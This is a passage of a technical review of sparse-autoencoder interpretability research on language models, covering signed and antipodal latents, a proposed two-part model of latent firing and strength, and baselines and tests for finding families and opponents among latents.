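Wieciech and colleagues looked for opposite meanings more systematically. They sampled 150 latents from their signed SAEs that fired in both directions, and collected 12 pieces of text for each side. Two language models described each side without being told which kind of latent it came from, then judged how the two sides were related. The models agreed on 135 latents, of which only two (1.5 per cent) had sides with opposite meanings. One of them contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plurals.

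| Sides compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Signed gated latents | 64% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Near-antipodal pairs in a gated SAE | 63% |
| Randomly paired latents | 65% |

The judges recognised a relation in only 75 per cent of cases when both sets of text came from the same side of one latent. Both judges could at least partly understand both sides of only 36 per cent of the signed latents, so they may have missed some oppositions. But they correctly labelled all four clear oppositions included as a check, and the signed latents did no better than random pairs. The latent for "man" and "woman" is therefore probably an exception.

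The training objective helps explain the result, because a signed latent can save space by representing two unrelated features that have opposite directions and rarely occur together. Toy models already give opposite directions to features that never occur together, regardless of what the features mean. Signed SAEs could therefore make latents harder to interpret, because a label for one side may be no help in interpreting the other.

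The two sides can still have opposite effects on the model's output. Wieciech and colleagues pushed activations both ways along a latent's direction and compared the resulting changes in next-token probabilities. Their score is 1 when the two changes are exact opposites and −1 when they are the same. Signed gated latents averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.49 and −0.35, because a push either way disrupted the model similarly.

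The near-antipodal pairs from the gated SAE also scored below zero. This is surprising, because if two decoder directions were exactly opposite, raising one latent would change the activation in the same way as giving the other a negative value. Many of the matched pairs may not have been very close to opposite, so their results, including the 63 per cent judged unrelated, may not apply to the pairs among dense latents, which are much closer to opposite.

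### Opposite meanings without opposite directions

Antonyms usually have a lot in common. "Hot" and "cold" are both adjectives about temperature and occur in similar sentences. Suppose their latents have the directions

$$d_{\text{hot}}=0.9\,t+0.44\,h,\qquad d_{\text{cold}}=0.9\,t-0.44\,h,$$

where $t$ is what the two words share, $h$ is the difference between them, and $t$ and $h$ are at right angles. The cosine between the latents is about 0.62, so a search for antipodal pairs would miss them. If the SAE had a separate latent for $t$ that fired on both words, the other two latents would only have to supply $h$ and $-h$, and they would be antipodal. The same antonyms could therefore have similar directions in one SAE and opposite directions in another.

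The "man" and "woman" example is consistent with this. The sentences were otherwise identical, so only the difference between the two words could change the latent's sign. The result shows that one direction separates the two words, but their full representations could still be similar.

Colour vision is a clearer case. People see red and green as opposites, and blue and yellow as opposites, but the sparse code Belsten and colleagues learned did not give either pair opposite directions.

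In language models, Sun and colleagues found high antipodality scores mainly among dense latents, and scores tended to be lower for latents that fired more rarely. By the median rule, a rare quantity with two opposite ends should produce two rare antipodal latents, so many rare latents would have a close opposite if language models represented most antonyms this way. The finding is therefore indirect evidence that most rare antonyms either do not lie at opposite ends of a line or share too much for their latents to point in nearly opposite directions.

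## Fitting the magnitude model to latents, and testing what it finds

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a fit of the sound model's second layer to SAE latents. The closest attempt instead uses the second layer to predict the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### The nearest attempt

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The second layer was a neural factorization machine, which makes predictions from its inputs and from products of pairs of inputs. Here the inputs are the latents' strengths $z_i$, and the target is the SAE's reconstruction error. In the usual form of such a model, the two parts of the prediction come from

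$$\sum_i w_i z_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i<k}(u_i\odot u_k)\,z_i z_k,$$

where $w_i$ is a vector for each latent, $u_i$ is a list of 300 learned numbers for each latent, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

After training on 5 million tokens, the second layer reduced the SAE's error on new text by 23 per cent. Claflin attributes 95.5 per cent of the correction to the first sum and 4.5 per cent to the products. When the two layers were trained together, the error was 41 per cent lower than for an SAE alone.

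The first sum shows little about how latents relate to one another. It adds $w_iz_i$ to the $d_iz_i$ already in the SAE's reconstruction, which amounts to changing the decoder direction from $d_i$ to $d_i+w_i$, a direction an ordinary SAE could have learned. In the first experiment, Claflin also kept only the SAE's 250 strongest latents at each token, which raised its error from 0.14 to 0.37 and left more error to correct than usual.

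The products cannot reveal opponents. If two latents never fire together, their product is zero on every token, so the training data contain no information about that pair.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) puts products of two and three latents into the SAE's decoder, so a latent for stars and a latent for coffee could jointly add a direction for Starbucks. These products describe what latents add to an activation when they fire together, while the sound model describes when features are likely to be strong. The learned weights for pairs had almost no correlation with how often the latents fired together (0.06), so they are a poor guide to the structure that the sound model describes.

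To interpret the second layer, Claflin also trained another SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the layer's 300-number output. One latent responded differently depending on whether a sentence was formal or informal and whether it was emotional or neutral. Fixing this latent at various values changed the language model's preference for formal and emotional words non-additively (p = 0.027), while a comparison latent had no such effect. This is only one latent, selected for its response to the same contrasts, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

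### Why exact zeros break the cost

Under the sound model, the loss for a silent latent is the logarithm of its scale, which falls without limit as the scale shrinks toward zero. The exponential distribution can concentrate more and more tightly near zero, but it always gives zero probability to a strength of exactly zero.

The penalty on second-layer activity does not reliably stop this fall. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.3 on each of ten latents, and the penalty $\alpha$ is 2. On a token where all ten latents are silent, moving the activity from 0 to −1 lowers the data term by 3 and adds a penalty of 2, so the objective falls by 1. Each further step of −1 lowers it by another 1, without limit. The objective has no minimum if a unit's weights on silent latents add up to more than $\alpha$, and training can make the weights that large with only a finite increase elsewhere in the objective.

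The sound model's coefficients also include many exact zeros. Młynarski and McDermott searched for the activities by gradient descent, and the limited number of steps may have kept the activities from diverging. In an SAE with 64 of 32,768 latents active, 99.8 per cent of the values are zero, so the problem would be harder to avoid.

A quick fix is to add a small constant to every strength, but the researcher's choice of constant would then determine how much silence counts relative to strength. For a latent with a resting scale of 0.002, correctly predicting silence can lower the loss by at most 2.0 if the constant is 0.0001, and by at most 6.6 if it is 0.000001.

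### A proposal in two parts

A better repair, which remains a proposal until someone tests it, is to model separately whether a latent fires and how strong it is when it does. Statisticians use such two-part models for other data with many zeros, such as daily rainfall. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that latent $i$ fires and $\lambda_i$ is the scale of its strength when it fires, then

$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}=a_i+\sum_j C_{ij}v_j,\qquad \log\lambda_i=\rho_i+\sum_j B_{ij}v_j.$$

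The same sparse activities $v_j$ drive both parts. The firing weights $C$ and the strength weights $B$ are separate because a context might make a latent more likely to fire without making it stronger. The cost for one latent on one token is

$$\begin{cases}-\log(1-\pi_i) & \text{if it is silent},\\[2pt] -\log\pi_i+\dfrac{z_i}{\lambda_i}+\log\lambda_i & \text{if it fires with strength } z_i.\end{cases}$$

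The penalties on activities and weights are unchanged. The loss for an inactive latent now cannot fall below zero, and the loss for an active one cannot fall below $1+\log z_i$, so the total loss has a lower bound.

With a JumpReLU SAE, one would first subtract each latent's threshold from its strength, because the latent cannot fire below it. One would also have to check that the strengths roughly follow an exponential distribution. Size should be less of an obstacle than for an Ising model, because with 32,768 latents and 1,000 units, the two sets of weights total about 66 million, compared with 537 million couplings. Giving each weight a time course, as in the sound model, would multiply the number of weights by the number of positions, so a first attempt might keep each unit's activity constant over a sentence or paragraph.

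The repair also changes how much a silent latent contributes. Suppose a latent fires on 1 token in 1,000 and has a firing weight of 3. An activity of 1 raises its firing probability to about 2 per cent, which lowers the loss by 3.0 if the latent fires. An activity of −1 lowers the probability to about 1 in 20,000, but this lowers the loss by only 0.001 if the latent is silent, because silence was already expected.

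A latent's silence is more informative when the context makes it likely to fire. If another unit has detected a recipe and raised the latent's firing probability to 30 per cent, correctly predicting silence can save up to 0.36. As with simple counts, opponents should therefore be easiest to find among frequent latents or among alternatives within one kind of text.

### How many units mutual exclusion needs

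The firing weights determine which latents the model can treat as opponents. Take a single unit whose activity averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$, which is $2/\alpha^2$ for the sparse prior in the sound model. Let $p_i$ be the firing probability of latent $i$ when the unit is at zero. If the weights are small, an activity of $v$ changes that probability by about $p_i(1-p_i)C_iv$. The latents are independent once $v$ is fixed, so the covariance of their on/off states is the average product of these changes:

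$$\operatorname{cov}_{ik}\approx p_i(1-p_i)\,p_k(1-p_k)\,C_iC_k\,\sigma^2.$$

The coupling between two latents is a quarter of the logarithm of their odds ratio. When the dependence is weak, that logarithm is the covariance divided by the two variances, $p_i(1-p_i)$ and $p_k(1-p_k)$. This leaves

$$J_{ik}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\,C_iC_k.$$

Latents whose weights have the same sign are therefore positively coupled, and those whose weights have opposite signs are negatively coupled. One unit can create negative couplings between two groups of latents, but it cannot make three latents mutually exclusive, because at least two of them would have weights of the same sign. This holds for large weights too, since two latents that both become more likely as $v$ rises cannot have a negative covariance.

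With several independent units, their contributions to the coupling between two latents add up. If we write each latent's weights on the $m$ units as a vector, with each entry multiplied by that unit's $\sigma$, the coupling is a quarter of the dot product of the two vectors. So $K$ mutually exclusive latents need $K$ vectors whose pairwise dot products are all negative. Two such vectors fit on a line, and three fit in a plane if they point 120 degrees apart.

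The general limit follows by removing one dimension at a time. Pick one vector $u$ and subtract from every other vector its component along $u$. The dot product of two remaining vectors $a$ and $b$ becomes

$$a\cdot b-\frac{(a\cdot u)(b\cdot u)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},$$

which is even lower than before, because $a\cdot u$ and $b\cdot u$ are both negative. There are now $K-1$ vectors with negative dot products in $m-1$ dimensions. After $m-1$ such steps, $K-m+1$ vectors remain on a line, which has room for only two. Hence $K\le m+1$, and $K$ mutually exclusive latents need at least $K-1$ units.

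Seven weekday latents would therefore need six units, plus another that raises all seven together if the model is also to represent that they belong to text about dates. This count is exact only for small weights, and latents that never fire together have strongly negative couplings, so six is a guide to what a fitted model would use, not a strict minimum. A unit that takes one of seven states at a time would suit weekdays better than signed units do.

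### Recovering planted groups

Młynarski and McDermott tested their algorithm on artificial coefficients generated from known units. A test for language models should start one step earlier, with artificial activations, because the SAE may lose features before a second layer can group them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 independent features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other types of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance. When the firing rates varied widely, as they do in language models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, and a second layer could not have grouped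 the features that the SAEs missed.

Correlation among family members adds a further difficulty. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are true features merges parts of correlated features. Even with enough latents, an SAE may divide a group differently each time it is trained. In an artificial test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), SAEs recovered the space spanned by a low-dimensional set of features, but not the individual features. A test with planted groups should therefore compare the spaces the groups span, or when the groups are active, rather than individual latents. It should also include data with families but no opponents.

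### Held-out text and shuffled latents

If a second layer has found real dependencies, it should assign a higher probability to the latents of text it wasn't trained on than a model without units does. The analyst should hide some of the latents on each token, infer the units' activities from the others, and score only the hidden ones. Otherwise the activities could be fitted to the same values they are supposed to predict.

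The baseline is data in which each latent's activation record is shifted along the text by a different random distance. This preserves the latent's firing rate, activation strengths and bursts but breaks its links with other latents, so units fitted to the shifted data should bring no gain on new text. Shifting records only within texts on the same subject would also preserve links due to subject matter, so any gain above this second baseline must come from finer patterns.

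But the total gain is a poor measure of opposition. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which never fire together. If animals occur on 10 per cent of tokens and birds on 2 per cent, it takes fewer bits to record whether there is an animal, and then whether it is a bird only if there is one, than to record the two latents separately.

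| Latents | Bits per token, recorded separately | Bits per token, bird recorded only if there is an animal | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds; other animals | 0.5436 | 0.5412 | 0.0024 |
| Birds; all animals | 0.6104 | 0.5412 | 0.0692 |

The saving is about 28 times as large when the two latents fire together as when they exclude each other. A second layer could therefore do well on new text by finding only families. An analyst could measure how much opponents contribute by refitting the model with non-negative weights and checking how much of the gain disappears. No one seems to have published a result of this kind for SAE latents.

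### Untrained models and frozen SAEs

A real dependency between latents may still come from the text alone. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to identify where the latents fired. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. The share of variance an SAE explains does not distinguish trained models from random ones well either. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about the same share for a trained and an untrained Pythia-70M.

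In trained models, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they usually stayed tied to one token or a few.

Single-token latents are enough to produce families. A random network still passes on the identity of each token, so its SAE could have latents for "flour" and "oven". These would fire in the same paragraphs because recipes contain both words, and a second layer would find a baking family in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues tested individual latents, but the same comparison between random and trained networks would work for groups. It should compare when the groups are active, since latents in one network's SAE may have no counterparts in the other's. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only small similarities between the SAE features of a random and an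 ordinary Pythia-70M.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but restricted the SAE, either by fixing its encoder or decoder at random starting values or by letting the decoder directions move only a little. The restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on description scores (0.87 against 0.90), on finding known concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features for a second layer to group.

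| Baseline | What stays the same | If a group still appears |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled latents | Firing rates and strengths | The fitting procedure produced it |
| Random language model | The text and the SAE's training | The text alone is enough to explain it |
| Partly frozen SAE | The text and the language model | It does not depend on the parts that the SAE could not learn |

### Other seeds and dictionary sizes

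Retraining an SAE with a different random seed gives a different set of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the latents of such SAEs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. For one with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42 per cent were shared, and about 35 per cent of the latents appeared in only one of nine SAEs. Larger dictionaries and a higher number of active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

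The amount of training text also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a close match in that SAE rose from 2 per cent after 5 million tokens to 29 per cent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already fairly good after 5 million. An SAE may therefore reconstruct well before its latents are stable enough to support claims about particular groups.

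Groups of latents could be more stable across runs than individual latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser criterion than Paulo and Belrose's. The latents that almost never reappeared still spanned much the same space in each run, which suggests that the SAEs divided a shared region in different ways. However, that space had about 60 per cent of the effective dimension of the whole activation space, which is much too large for a single family.

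Because so many latents have no counterpart in another run, comparing groups by their members works poorly. One could instead run two second layers on the same text and correlate their units' activities, ignoring the sign. Two units that rise and fall together represent the same pattern, even if none of their latents match.

Changing the dictionary size is a harder test because it changes the features as well as their starting values. If a latent splits in a larger SAE, its family should survive, and the unit's weight should pass to the new latents. An opponent pair that appears only after a split is more likely to be two parts of one feature. A family that appears only in a small SAE may reflect the merging that Chanin and colleagues describe.

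### Labels from judges who do not know the groups

People can find a theme in almost any list, so a label is stronger evidence if the judges do not know which latents the second layer grouped. They could try to pick out a few intruders added to each group that fire as often as the real members. For an opponent unit, they could describe each side separately and then judge whether the descriptions are opposites, with sides from different units mixed in as a control. Wieciech and colleagues used a similar procedure for signed latents and found hardly any opposite meanings.

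The choice of examples matters as much as the choice of judges. Claflin collected the text that most strongly activated second-layer latents and found mostly punctuation and words such as "that", even for latents that affected the model's output. Judges should therefore see examples from the whole range of a unit's activity, including the negative end.

A latent or group may not reappear even if it has a good label. Paulo and Belrose found clear descriptions for many latents that had no counterpart in another SAE. But GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents with 88 per cent accuracy when Gerasimov and colleagues gave it only the descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, so a family of word fragments deserves more suspicion than a family of phrases or grammatical roles.

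### Changing a whole group

None of these tests shows that the language model uses a group. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (December 2025) reported in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that correlations are a poor guide to the effects of changing latents. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. By correlational measures, most latents responded to at most one property. Each property was spread over many latents, and predictions of a property kept improving until they used at least ten latents.

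The researchers then strengthened the most influential latent for each property and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure what changed. Most latents also affected other properties. On average, the effect on the intended property was 0.25 to 0.62 times the combined effect on the others, depending on the model and the SAE. Some of these side effects may be due to the strength of the intervention, which set each latent to five times its highest normal value.

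When the researchers changed two latents at once, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. Each pair combined latents for unrelated properties, so it is unclear whether the effects of latents in the same family also add up.

For a family, an analyst could raise or remove all members together, in proportion to their weights in the second-layer unit. If effects are additive, any collection of latents with similar individual effects would produce a large joint effect, even if they do not function as a group in the model. Random groups are therefore too easy a comparison, and groups with similar decoder directions and firing rates would be better. The analyst should also check whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the members' separate effects.

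Firing rates need particular care. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because the unstable latents fired less often. Removing the unstable ones still affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. A group of such latents might have little influence even if it forms a real statistical pattern.

If two groups of latents are opponents, strengthening one should weaken the other's features in later layers, or push the output the opposite way, more than strengthening an unrelated group would. Opposite weights in a magnitude model do not guarantee this result, because two groups can alternate in text without either inhibiting the other in the language model, just as clicks do not suppress harmonics in a recording. A failed intervention would be evidence against opposition in the language model's computation, but the opposition in the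 statistics of its latents could still be real.
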